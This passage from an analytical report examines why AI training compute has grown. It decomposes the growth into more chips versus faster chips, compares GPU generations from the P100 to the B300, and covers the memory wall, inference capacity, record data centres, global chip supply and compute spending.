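The record holders at the start and end of the period show the same even split. In January 2019, the US government's Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had the most chips, with 27,648 V100s. By March 2025, xAI's Colossus had 200,000 H100s and H200s. Colossus had 7.2 times as many chips as Summit, each with 7.9 times the peak 16-bit speed, giving it 57 times the computing power.

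The measured growth in chip numbers is lower because the data start with machines like Summit, which the US government built for scientific research. In 2019, Summit already had more chips than OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4 three years later. Pilz and colleagues think including systems from before 2019 would probably lower the growth further, but their earlier data are too incomplete to test this.

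Chip speed accounts for most of the disagreement. Pilz and colleagues compare their 1.6x with the general trend of 1.38x a year for AI chips in FP16, and suggest that the leading supercomputers improved faster because their owners bought leading chips instead of average ones. This doesn't fully explain the gap with Epoch AI's 1.41x, since frontier developers buy leading chips too. The mix of chips may also matter. V100s made up more than 90% of the installed performance in the supercomputer data between 2019 and 2021, and the data covers Google's TPUs poorly because Google publishes little about where it uses them. Google has trained many frontier models on TPUs, so TPUs make up a larger share of Epoch AI's sample.

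The match between 2.4x and 2.5x is also less exact than it looks. Counting only company-owned supercomputers raises the growth to 2.7x a year. Pilz and colleagues also estimated how much computing power the largest training runs needed, by dividing their training compute by their duration and an assumed utilisation of 40%. That requirement grew 3.4x a year. The computing power of company-owned machines, measured in each machine's fastest number format, grew 3.0x a year, which was not significantly different from 3.4x. Estimates of the growth in computing power therefore range from about 2.4x to 3.4x a year, depending on the systems and number formats used.

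### From GPT-4 to Grok 3

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It estimates that Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 22 times as much. Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's hardware or training time. The usual figures are about 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days at 32–36% utilisation. They appear in *GPT-4 Tokens*, an undated web page that seems to repost a report by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm that said it had gathered its information from many sources. Lee (2025) also gives 90 to 100 days in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. That duration comes from Epoch AI's database, which relies on secondhand reports for GPT-4, so it is not independent confirmation.

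The chip count for Grok 3 is better supported. Fortune (2024) reported that Colossus came online at the start of September 2024 with 100,000 H100s, before xAI expanded it. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* inferred from the timing that xAI had pre-trained the model there. The training time has to be calculated from the reported total of around 200 million GPU-hours (R&D World), which would take 100,000 chips about 83 days. This fits within the five and a half months between the opening of Colossus and the release of Grok 3. If xAI also used some of the chips added later, the run took fewer days.

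The number format makes the largest difference. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, 200 million GPU-hours would need 65% utilisation to produce 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well above the usual 30–50%. FP8 doubles the peak to 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, which lowers the required utilisation to 32%. Epoch AI's estimate therefore makes sense if xAI trained mostly in FP8.

The total may also be smaller. Musk said that Grok 3's pre-training took ten times as much compute as Grok 2, for which Epoch AI estimates 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would put Grok 3 at 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is what the reported GPU-hours would produce in BF16 at an ordinary 42% utilisation. His statement covers only pre-training, so it doesn't rule out the higher figure.

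The table works through both cases, with the ratio to GPT-4 in brackets. Utilisation is the value needed to reach each total.

| Factor | GPT-4 | Grok 3, if trained in FP8 | Grok 3, if trained in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (reported or inferred) | 25,000 A100s | 100,000 H100s (4.0x) | 100,000 H100s (4.0x) |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip (manufacturer's figure) | 312 trillion, in BF16 | 1,979 trillion (6.3x) | 989 trillion (3.2x) |
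| Training time (estimated) | 95 days | 83 days (0.88x) | 83 days (0.88x) |
| Utilisation (calculated) | 33% | 32% (0.98x) | 42% (1.3x) |
| Training compute (estimated) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP (22x) | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP (14x) |

In the FP8 case, faster chips account for 60% of the growth and more chips for 45%. These add up to more than 100% because shorter training time subtracts about 4% and utilisation also falls slightly. In the BF16 case, more chips account for 52% and faster chips for 43%. Because the two cases rank the factors differently, they don't show which one mattered more.

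It also differs from the average trend. The number of chips grew about 2.1x a year between the two models, compared with 1.69x in Epoch AI's breakdown, and training time did not grow. Chip speed rose at least 1.8x a year because the second model used a newer generation of chips. Epoch AI also warned, in its analysis of the later model Grok 4, that xAI's public statements are "often vague".

### Why the split does not measure causes

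Computing power always equals the number of chips multiplied by their speed, so the shares describe how the total grew, but not how much it would have grown if chips had stopped improving. Removing the 1.41x for faster chips from Epoch AI's breakdown would leave growth of about 2.6x a year, but only if developers had still bought the same number of chips and trained for just as long.

With slower chips, developers would probably have changed their plans. They would have needed more chips or longer runs to reach the same compute. Matching the 16-bit speed of 100,000 H100s takes about 317,000 A100s, and the larger cluster is harder to run because more chips can fail. Slower chips also make each operation more expensive, so some large training runs might not have been worth paying for.

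The same growth can also be split between higher spending and more computing power per dollar. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers rose 1.9x a year after inflation, while their performance rose 2.5x, so computing power per dollar improved about 1.3x a year. Using logarithms again, higher spending supplies about 70% of the growth and cheaper computing about 30%, compared with an even split between more chips and faster ones. The shares differ because newer chips cost more. Hardware cost per chip rose by nearly 20% a year, so part of the increase in speed came from spending more on each chip. The 70% share is consistent with Epoch AI's view that most of the growth in training compute since 2010 came from increased spending.

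Neither split is wrong, and neither shows how spending would have responded if computing had not become cheaper. That depends on the price elasticity of demand, meaning the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity, ε, is constant and the other causes of growth stay the same, a simple formula gives the growth in computing power if each dollar had bought no more of it over time:

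> growth without cheaper computing = 2.5 ÷ 1.32^ε

If computing stopped getting cheaper, growth would stay at 2.5x a year at an elasticity of zero, because developers would buy the computing power they want at any price. Growth would fall to 1.9x at an elasticity of one, where developers spend a fixed budget, and to 1.4x at an elasticity of two, where cheaper computing attracts additional spending. The breakdowns of past growth are compatible with all three cases.

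Better chips could also have increased investment indirectly. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment pays for more and better chips, which produce more capable AI systems, which attract users and further investment. If this is right, some of the growth that the breakdown attributes to the number of chips happened because earlier chips had become faster.

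## Why does each chip do more work than the last generation?

The peak speed of AI chips has risen by about 35% to 70% a year, depending on which chips and circuits researchers count. Manufacturers have packed more transistors onto each chip, added specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, and used number formats with fewer bits. Since 2024, NVIDIA has also joined two pieces of silicon in one package. Memory and the connections between chips have improved more slowly, which makes it harder to use all the added speed.

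### Measured rates of improvement

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 47 chips that researchers commonly used for machine learning between 2010 and 2023. Their peak FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years, or grew about 35% a year, and a larger set of 1,948 general GPUs improved at nearly the same rate. Epoch AI's current figure for 16-bit arithmetic is 36% a year. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found much faster growth in 102 data-centre GPUs that NVIDIA released between 2007 and 2025.

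| Analysis | What it measures | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 | FP32, machine-learning chips | 1.35x | 2.3 years |
| Epoch AI, current | 16-bit, machine-learning chips | 1.36x | 2.3 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 32-bit, all NVIDIA data-centre GPUs | 1.51x | 1.67 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 16-bit, all NVIDIA data-centre GPUs | 1.62x | 1.43 years |
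| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 16-bit, NVIDIA's fastest GPU each year | 1.69x | 1.32 years |

Part of the gap comes from the choice of chips. Epoch AI includes GPUs and TPUs that trained a notable model or that major cloud companies rent out for machine learning. Consumer graphics cards and little-used chips therefore count as much as NVIDIA's flagships.

The estimates also differ in how they treat matrix units, the circuits that do the matrix multiplications that make up most of the work in AI. NVIDIA calls its version Tensor Cores and introduced them with the V100 in 2017. Epoch AI tracks them separately, so its 36% leaves out the gain from switching to them. Del Sozzo and colleagues use the speed of a chip's general-purpose cores until Tensor Cores become available, and Tensor Core speed after that. For NVIDIA chips from before 2016, which had no 16-bit hardware, they use FP32 speed. Their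 trend therefore includes the one-time switches to 16-bit hardware and to Tensor Cores.

Del Sozzo and colleagues combine the two kinds of circuit because they share limited space on the chip. Combining them is a reasonable way to describe what buyers gained, but a poor basis for a forecast. The V100 was about six times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as the P100, which NVIDIA had released 14 months earlier. Between the V100 and the B300 of August 2025, which both have Tensor Cores, peak 16-bit speed rose 20-fold, or 1.44x a year. That is close to the 1.41x a year that Epoch AI found in frontier training runs since 2018.

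"Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gives a far higher figure of about 2.4x a year. In the version Huang presented in 2024, peak speed rose about 1,000-fold in eight years, from 19 trillion FLOP/s on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200. But the P100 figure is for FP16, while the B200 figure is for FP4, a 4-bit format, and assumes sparsity. Without the factor of two from sparsity and the factor of four from shorter numbers, the gain is about 130-fold, or 1.84x a year, and part of that came from the arrival of matrix units.

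### What changes between generations

The table shows peak speeds in trillions of FLOP/s without sparsity. The 16-bit figures are for Tensor Cores, except on the P100, which had none.

| Chip | Release | FP32, general cores | 16-bit | 16-bit gain over previous chip | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | April 2016 | 11 | 21 | | 16 GB |
| V100 | June 2017 | 16 | 125 | 6.0x | 16 GB |
| A100 (80 GB version) | November 2020 | 19 | 312 | 2.5x | 80 GB |
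| H100 | September 2022 | 67 | 989 | 3.2x | 80 GB |
| B200 | March 2024 | 62 | 2,200 | 2.2x | 192 GB |
| B300 | August 2025 | 80 | 2,500 | 1.1x | 270 GB |

**More transistors.** Transistors are the tiny switches that make up a chip's circuits, and a chip with more of them can do more calculations at once. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, the number of transistors per chip doubled every 2.9 years, while FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years. If speed rises in proportion to the number of transistors, they can account for about 80% of its growth. Clock speed, the number of steps a chip takes per second, did not change significantly.

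**Matrix units.** A general-purpose core performs one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. A first-generation Tensor Core multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices and added a third. Each of the 16 numbers in the result takes four multiplications and four additions, so the unit did 64 of each per cycle. It also needed fewer instructions per operation, and less data because it used each number in the two multiplied matrices four times. Later Tensor Cores multiply larger matrices and do more operations per cycle.

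Newer chips do more work partly because they use shorter numbers. Halving the number of bits usually doubles peak speed, because the circuits take up less space and each number takes half the memory. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, chips with 16-bit matrix units were on average about eight times as fast in that format as in ordinary 32-bit format (FP32). FP32 speed doubles every 2.3 years, so it would have taken about seven years to improve that much. The H100's gain was about 15-fold, but part of it came from the matrix units rather than the shorter format.

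**Larger packages.** According to Epoch AI, chipmaking equipment can print a die (a single piece of silicon) of at most 858 square millimetres. Larger dies are also more likely to contain defects. NVIDIA designed the H100's die with 18,432 general-purpose cores but sells it with at most 16,896 switched on, partly so that it can disable faulty ones. With its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, NVIDIA began building each GPU from two dies joined by a fast connection. The B200 does 16-bit calculations 2.2 times as fast as the H100, but each of its dies is only about 10% faster than the H100's.

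The step from the H100 to the B300 shows how much each change can contribute. At the H100's fastest, in FP8, it reaches 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. The B300 reaches 4,500 trillion in FP8 and 14,000 trillion in FP4, so its top speed is 7.1 times as high:

> 2 (dies) × 1.14 (FP8 speed per die) × 3.1 (FP4 instead of FP8) = 7.1

Measured on a log scale, as in the breakdown of training compute, the shorter format accounts for 58% of this gain, the second die for 35%, and faster dies for only 7%. A training run that stays in FP8 gains at most 2.3x. Developers often don't train in the shortest format the chip supports, because shorter formats can make the model less accurate.

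NVIDIA has also given up some performance that AI developers rarely need. The B200 is slower than the H100 in ordinary FP32, and the 64-bit speed that scientists use for simulations has fallen since 2022. Reassigning chip space this way has limits, and so does shortening the numbers, because FP4's four bits can be halved only twice before reaching a single bit.

### Comparing chips in H100-equivalents

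Analysts calculate H100-equivalents by adding up the result of this formula for each type of chip:

> H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip ÷ peak FLOP/s of an H100

Chip speeds should be compared in the same number format. In 16-bit arithmetic, a B300 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100-equivalents. That was about 65% more chips than in the previous quarter but twice as much computing power, so the average chip was about 1.2 times as powerful.

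The result depends on the format and on what the buyer needs. One B300 can count as anything from 1.2 to 7.1 H100s:

| Measure | H100 | B300 | B300 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 on general cores, trillion FLOP/s | 67 | 80 | 1.2x |
| FP8, trillion FLOP/s | 1,979 | 4,500 | 2.3x |
| 16-bit, trillion FLOP/s | 989 | 2,500 | 2.5x |
| Memory, GB | 80 | 270 | 3.4x |
| US export-control score | 15,800 | 56,000 | 3.5x |
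| Fastest format on each chip, trillion FLOP/s | 1,979 (FP8) | 14,000 (FP4) | 7.1x |

The US export-control score, called total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. The H100 scores about 15,800 in both BF16 and FP8, because halving the bits doubles the speed. A shorter format raises the score only when halving the bits more than doubles the speed, as FP4 does on the B300.

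Which chip is faster can depend on the number format. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD's MI355X was 12% faster than the B300 in 16-bit arithmetic and 63 times as fast in 64-bit, but the B300 was seven times as fast in 32-bit. The format also affects which chip offers the best value. In Epoch AI's data, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX gaming card offered the most FP32 operations per dollar in 2023. In a 4-bit format, NVIDIA's RTX 4090 offered about ten times as many operations per dollar as the AMD card.

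### Why memory and connections hold chips back

A chip can calculate only as fast as data reaches it. The H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second but read only about 3.3 trillion bytes per second from its main memory, so it has to do about 300 operations with every byte to reach its peak speed. The P100 needed only about 29. Engineers call this widening gap between calculation speed and memory speed the memory wall. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, doubled every 3.4 years, less than half as often as 16-bit speed did. Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that bandwidth doubled about every four years.

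How much memory speed limits a model depends on how often the chip can reuse the data it reads. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, and the model uses it for about two operations per token, or one operation per byte. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so it has to process about 300 tokens each time it reads the parameters to stay busy. In training, developers can process thousands of tokens at once because they already have the text. A model writing a reply produces its tokens one after another, so a company must serve hundreds of users at once to keep the chip busy.

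Those users can share one copy of the parameters, but each needs a separate cache, which is a record of the text so far. When the texts are long, the chip spends more of its time reading caches, and the caches can fill its memory before there are enough users to keep its arithmetic units busy.

Models too large for one chip also depend on the connections between chips. NVIDIA's NVLink connects each H100 to the other GPUs in its server at 900 billion bytes per second, about a quarter of the H100's memory bandwidth. Traffic between more distant machines travels over Ethernet or InfiniBand and passes through PCI Express. This standard connection carried 128 billion bytes per second in 2023, only four times as much as in 2011.

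### Inference capacity in 2026

Because of these limits, computing capacity can grow much faster for some kinds of work than for others. Epoch AI's Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compared all the AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2025 with those sold by the second quarter of 2026. Their total peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6x, while their capacity for agentic inference (running trained models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6x.

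Li measured this capacity with an index that he introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s, and estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once. The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives the workload as requests that each have 262,000 tokens of earlier text in the cache and add about 1,000 new ones. The 90% interval for the growth is 4.2x to 5.1x, but it covers only uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies sold.

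Most of the difference comes from NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which supplied about 73% of the inference capacity in mid-2026 but only 50% of the peak computing power. By Li's estimate, a GB300, which combines Blackwell GPUs with an NVIDIA processor, has eight times the capacity per GPU of an H200. The H200 has the same peak 16-bit speed as the H100, so the GB300's gain in FP8 is only about 2.3x. The remaining 3.5x or so comes from things that an 8-bit comparison doesn't measure, such as memory, connections and support for FP4.

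Benchmarks also show a large gain, but its size is uncertain. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, found that Blackwell systems can serve significantly more coding agents per megawatt than systems from the H200's generation. NVIDIA reports that the GB300 can serve up to 20 times as many per megawatt as the H200 when running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That is a chip maker's best case, and the requests averaged only about 27,000 tokens. In a check of Li's index with another model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput.

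The 4.6x growth is unlikely to continue. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much inference capacity as those sold a year earlier. If the capacity sold keeps growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will slow towards 3.3x. The next generation also brings a smaller gain. In Li's model, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin has about 2.2 times the inference capacity of the GB300 per GPU. NVIDIA lists a peak of 50,000 trillion FLOP/s in FP4 for Vera Rubin, about 3.6 times the B300's, so this time peak speed would rise faster than inference capacity.

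Inference capacity also affects training, because models generate attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. When those attempts are long, a chip's memory can matter more than its peak FLOP/s.

### Performance per dollar and per watt

Newer chips cost more and use more power, so computing per dollar and per watt has improved more slowly than speed per chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit performance per dollar rose 41% a year across NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, while performance alone rose 62%. For the fastest GPU each year, launch prices rose 23% a year and power consumption 8.6%. These chips therefore delivered about 37% more computing per dollar and 55% more per watt each year. Epoch AI's 2023 figures for 32-bit (FP32) performance were annual gains of 39% per dollar and 26% per watt.

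The price figures are less reliable than the speed figures. NVIDIA usually doesn't publish prices for its best chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the GPUs out of their price analysis. They also didn't adjust for inflation, whereas Epoch AI did.

Within the same number format, work per watt has recently improved much more slowly than the long-run average of 55% a year. The B300 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 at 16-bit arithmetic, but it uses about 1,100 watts compared with about 700, so it does only 1.6 times as much work per watt. Over the three years between them, that is an improvement of about 18% a year. The long-run average includes the introduction of Tensor Cores and 16-bit arithmetic. Memory may also limit further gains per dollar, since it had grown to nearly two-thirds of the component costs of AI chips by May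 2026, according to Epoch AI.

If the best GPU costs 23% more each year, a fixed budget buys about 19% fewer GPUs each year, but their combined speed still rises by 37%. Frontier developers have instead grown the number of chips in their training runs 1.69x a year. At these prices, their spending on chips would have to grow about 2.1x a year, similar to the 1.9x after inflation that Pilz and colleagues found for leading supercomputers. The power those chips need would grow about 1.8x a year.

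## Where do the additional chips come from?

Most of the additional chips come from technology companies spending more each year on larger data centres. The largest training runs used hundreds of chips in 2016 and about 100,000 by the end of 2024. The computing power of the largest data centre has roughly tripled each year since August 2024, and the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025.

### Chips per training run

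In 2016, Google researchers used 800 GPUs at once to search for better neural-network designs. Each GPU trained its own small network, so the chips needed to exchange little data. Later runs used far more chips on a single model. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s in 2022, Meta used up to 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and xAI probably used about 100,000 H100s for Grok 3 a few months later.

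The number of chips grew from 800 to 100,000 in about eight years, or 1.8x a year, close to the 1.69x that Epoch AI measured for frontier models since 2018. The growth was uneven, though. Meta used about a third fewer chips than OpenAI had, but each was 3.2 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, so its cluster had twice the computing power.

### The largest supercomputers

Growth in the compute used for single training runs depends on how many chips a company can install in one place. Pilz and colleagues collected data on 501 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. They included a system if it was on one continuous campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system when it started operating. Among the ten fastest systems at each date, performance grew 2.5x a year, power requirements 2.0x, and the cost of hardware 1.9x after inflation.

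The record holders show how irregular this growth was. The table gives H100-equivalents in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Date | Leading system | Chips | H100-equivalents | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit (US government) | 28,000 | 3,500 | 13 MW | $200 million |
| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight (China) | 108,000 | 6,000 | unknown | unknown |
| June 2022 | Frontier (US government) | 38,000 | 14,600 | 40 MW | $600 million |
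| June 2024 | Meta GenAI 2024a | 25,000 | 24,600 | 40 MW | $900 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus (xAI) | 200,000 | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |

Between June 2019 and June 2024, the computing power of the leading system rose sevenfold. All of the gain came from faster chips, since Meta's machine, the leader in June 2024, had slightly fewer chips than Summit, the leader in June 2019. Over the next nine months, the number of chips in the leading system rose eightfold while their speed stayed the same. The even split between more chips and faster chips in Pilz and colleagues' analysis is therefore an average over 57 systems and six years, and doesn't describe a typical year. Pilz and colleagues were unsure whether to count OceanLight's processors as AI chips, because they also do the work of ordinary CPUs.

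The jump also reflects a shift toward company ownership. Companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The most expensive government machines, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each, less than a tenth of the estimated cost of Colossus.

The dataset behind these figures covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, including about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. Its coverage is better for the systems most relevant here, with about half of those used in the 25 largest training runs. Where owners did not publish a cost, Pilz and colleagues calculated one from chip prices, and they expect 90% of their cost figures to be within a factor of three of the true cost.

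Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned supercomputers had about ten times the computing power that the largest known training runs required. Companies also used their machines to run experiments, train smaller models and serve customers.

### The record for a single data centre

Epoch AI tracks the largest data centre by computing power, with data from August 2024 onward. A few owners publish their chip numbers, but for most sites Epoch AI estimates power capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements, then multiplies it by the computing power per watt of the chips the owner mainly uses.

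In August 2024, the largest AI computing site was Google's in Papillion, Nebraska, with a capacity of 80,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus reached 200,000 in February 2025, and a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, reached 470,000 in December. Meta's Prometheus site reached 760,000 in May 2026. A line fitted to these and the other record-holding sites gives growth of 3.3x a year, or a doubling every seven months.

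With so few data points, small errors can change the estimated growth rate a lot. Epoch AI varied the sizes and dates at random within their likely errors, and 90% of the resulting growth factors fell between 2.3x and 5.1x a year. Pilz and colleagues' 2.5x is inside this range, so the two studies don't clearly disagree. They also measured different things. Pilz and colleagues followed the top ten systems in 16-bit arithmetic from 2019, while Epoch AI followed one record in 8-bit arithmetic, starting when the first data centres of the AI investment boom were opening.

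Still, recent growth was faster than the older trend. Pilz and colleagues extended that trend to project a leading system of about 500,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026. Prometheus was already 50% larger than that a month earlier. The switch from 16-bit to 8-bit comparisons explains only a small part of the gap.

The record for power capacity has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3x a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Dividing the 3.3x annual growth in computing power by 2.3 gives an improvement of about 1.4x a year in computing power per watt, so most of the growth came from sites that draw more electricity.

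By November 2026, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest AI data centre. It had projected that the site would have the computing power of 1.1 million H100 chips in July, and expected no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027.

### The world's supply of chips

Epoch AI estimates worldwide chip sales from company revenues, other financial disclosures and analyst reports. Its figures for the third quarter of 2025 add up to about 2.7 million AI chips, with the combined computing power of 3.9 million H100s. NVIDIA supplied 38% of the chips but 61% of the computing power. Google supplied about 20% of the computing power, Amazon 10%, and AMD and Huawei the rest.

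The same data show how much of the growth in sales came from selling more chips. The table compares NVIDIA's sales in two quarters, two years apart.

| NVIDIA's sales | Q3 2023 | Q3 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 400,000 | 1,032,000 | 1.6x |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.86 | 2.30 | 1.6x |
| Total H100-equivalents | 343,000 | 2,373,000 | 2.6x |

If each GPU package counts as one chip, more chips and faster chips contributed equally to the growth in computing power, as in the leading supercomputers. But most of the GPUs that NVIDIA sold in 2025 contain two dies, while those from 2023 contain one. The number of dies grew 2.2x a year, which accounts for 81% of the growth in computing power. Much of the increase in speed per package therefore comes from extra silicon, which factories also have to produce.

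Epoch AI found that the computing capacity sold each quarter, across all the companies it covers, has grown 3.3x a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. It presents this figure as growth in the total capacity available, which also includes chips sold in earlier quarters.

In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI found that additions grew about 6x in 2023, when developers rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and about 2.5x a year since 2024. One year at 6x and two years at 2.5x average out to 3.3x a year, which matches the older figure, but that figure no longer describes current growth well. Epoch AI also found signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they were not statistically significant. They could also reflect a lull before sales of NVIDIA's next generation of chips, Rubin. The company's results for the quarter ending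 in July 2026 did not yet include Rubin sales.

### Why the stock and its additions grow at different rates

The stock contains every chip still in use, while additions are the chips that arrive in a given period. If few chips retire, the two are related as follows:

> growth factor of the stock = 1 + (additions during the year ÷ stock at the start of the year)

If the number of chips added each year grows by a constant factor, the total stock eventually grows by that factor too. When growth in additions slows, growth in the stock takes longer to slow, because the new chips are still many compared with the small stock from earlier years.

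Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of computing power tripled in 2025, while the amount newly installed was 2.7 times as large as in 2024. The stock's growth in 2024 can be calculated from these two figures. The table sets the stock at the end of 2024 to 1, and its last row assumes that additions grow 2.5x in 2026.

| Year | Additions | Stock at end of year | Growth in additions | Growth in stock |
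|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.74 | 1.0 | | 3.9x |
| 2025 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.7x | 3.0x |
| 2026, assumed | 5.0 | 8.0 | 2.5x | 2.7x |

For the stock to triple in 2025, additions that year had to equal twice the starting stock. Additions in 2024 were therefore 2 ÷ 2.7, or 0.74, of that starting stock, and everything installed before 2024 made up the other 0.26. This means the stock grew almost fourfold in 2024, and its growth has been slowing towards that of additions. Li estimates that the total 8-bit speed of all chips sold grew 2.6x in the year to mid-2026, which is close to what the last row implies.

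Sales also exceed working capacity, because companies need time to install chips. Epoch AI assumes a delay of about three months when it compares sales with the data centres it has found. It counts 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

### From spending to chips

Frontier model developers often don't buy their own chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. The cloud company pays for the chips in advance, and the developer pays rent for years, so adding up both companies' spending would count the same chips twice.

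Epoch AI reported that capital spending by the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, quadrupled between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and early 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the expected total for 2026 at nearly $700 billion. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom.

Only part of this money goes to chips. Colossus gives a rough idea of the rest:

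- Epoch AI lists a price of $25,000 for an H100.
- The hardware estimate of $7 billion for 200,000 chips comes to $35,000 per chip, which includes processors, switches and other equipment.
- Pilz and colleagues put the cost of buildings and power systems at about $10 billion per gigawatt. For a site of 300 megawatts, that adds $15,000 per chip.

The full cost is therefore about $50,000 per chip, or $33 billion per gigawatt, which is twice the price of the chips alone. Newer sites may cost more. The Information reports that NVIDIA's Jensen Huang has estimated that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion.

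A single training run costs much less than the cluster it runs on, because the hardware remains useful afterwards. If equipment worth $35,000 per chip lasts four years in continuous use, it costs about $1 per chip-hour. The 200 million GPU-hours reported for Grok 3 would then cost about $200 million, compared with $3.5 billion to buy hardware for 100,000 chips. This estimate excludes electricity, buildings, staff and experiments before the final run.

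Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate by Ben Cottier and colleagues that the total cost of training frontier models has grown 2.4x a year, with an interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. Hardware costs for leading supercomputers grew more slowly, at 1.9x a year. Training runs have become longer, so each one uses up more of a machine's life. The cost of research staff has also risen.

Developers' total spending on compute has grown even faster in recent years. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, which together made up 70% of its $9.7 billion in expenses. Compute's share of expenses was about 60% at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers.

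OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published its power capacity over several years. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, using the mix of chips that NVIDIA sold each year because OpenAI mostly uses NVIDIA hardware. In two years, power capacity grew 9.5-fold and computing power grew 17-fold. The remaining factor of 1.8 came from newer chips that do more computation per watt.

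### Budgets and performance per dollar

The computing power a developer can install depends on its hardware budget and on how much each dollar buys. The growth factors multiply:

> growth in computing power = growth in budget × growth in computing power per dollar

Pilz and colleagues' figures imply that performance per dollar improved about 1.32x a year. Suppose a company that built a $7 billion system with 200,000 H100-equivalents builds another a year later, and raises its budget by the usual 1.9x to $13.3 billion. It would get:

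> 200,000 × 1.9 × 1.32 ≈ 500,000 H100-equivalents

It would get only 264,000 with the previous budget of $7 billion, and 380,000 with the larger budget but no improvement in chips. Neither factor alone would produce growth of 2.5x a year.

The formula also gives a rough estimate for OpenAI. If its compute budget triples in 2026 and each dollar buys 1.32 times as much, its computing power would grow about fourfold, as it did in 2024 and again in 2025. Actual growth could be lower because OpenAI reportedly rents most of its chips on long contracts, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains, so part of the budget pays for older chips at prices agreed earlier.

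### Training across several sites

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had almost four times as much computing power as the largest data centre in the world. Google's capacity is even more spread out. In Epoch AI's data for the end of May 2026, 13 Google sites have a combined 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and the largest has 310,000. A developer that could train one model across several sites would have a much larger cluster without needing all the electricity in one place.

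Some developers have reportedly trained a model across several supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues name Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as examples. But Epoch AI describes clusters that span several campuses as uncommon and demonstrated only below frontier scale. Gemini 1.0 was a frontier model when it came out, so Epoch AI may be comparing such runs with the much larger clusters of 2026.

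The simplest method is to give each site a complete copy of the model and a different part of the training data. In every training step, each site calculates a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how to adjust that parameter. The sites then exchange gradients, average them and make the same adjustment, so their copies stay identical.

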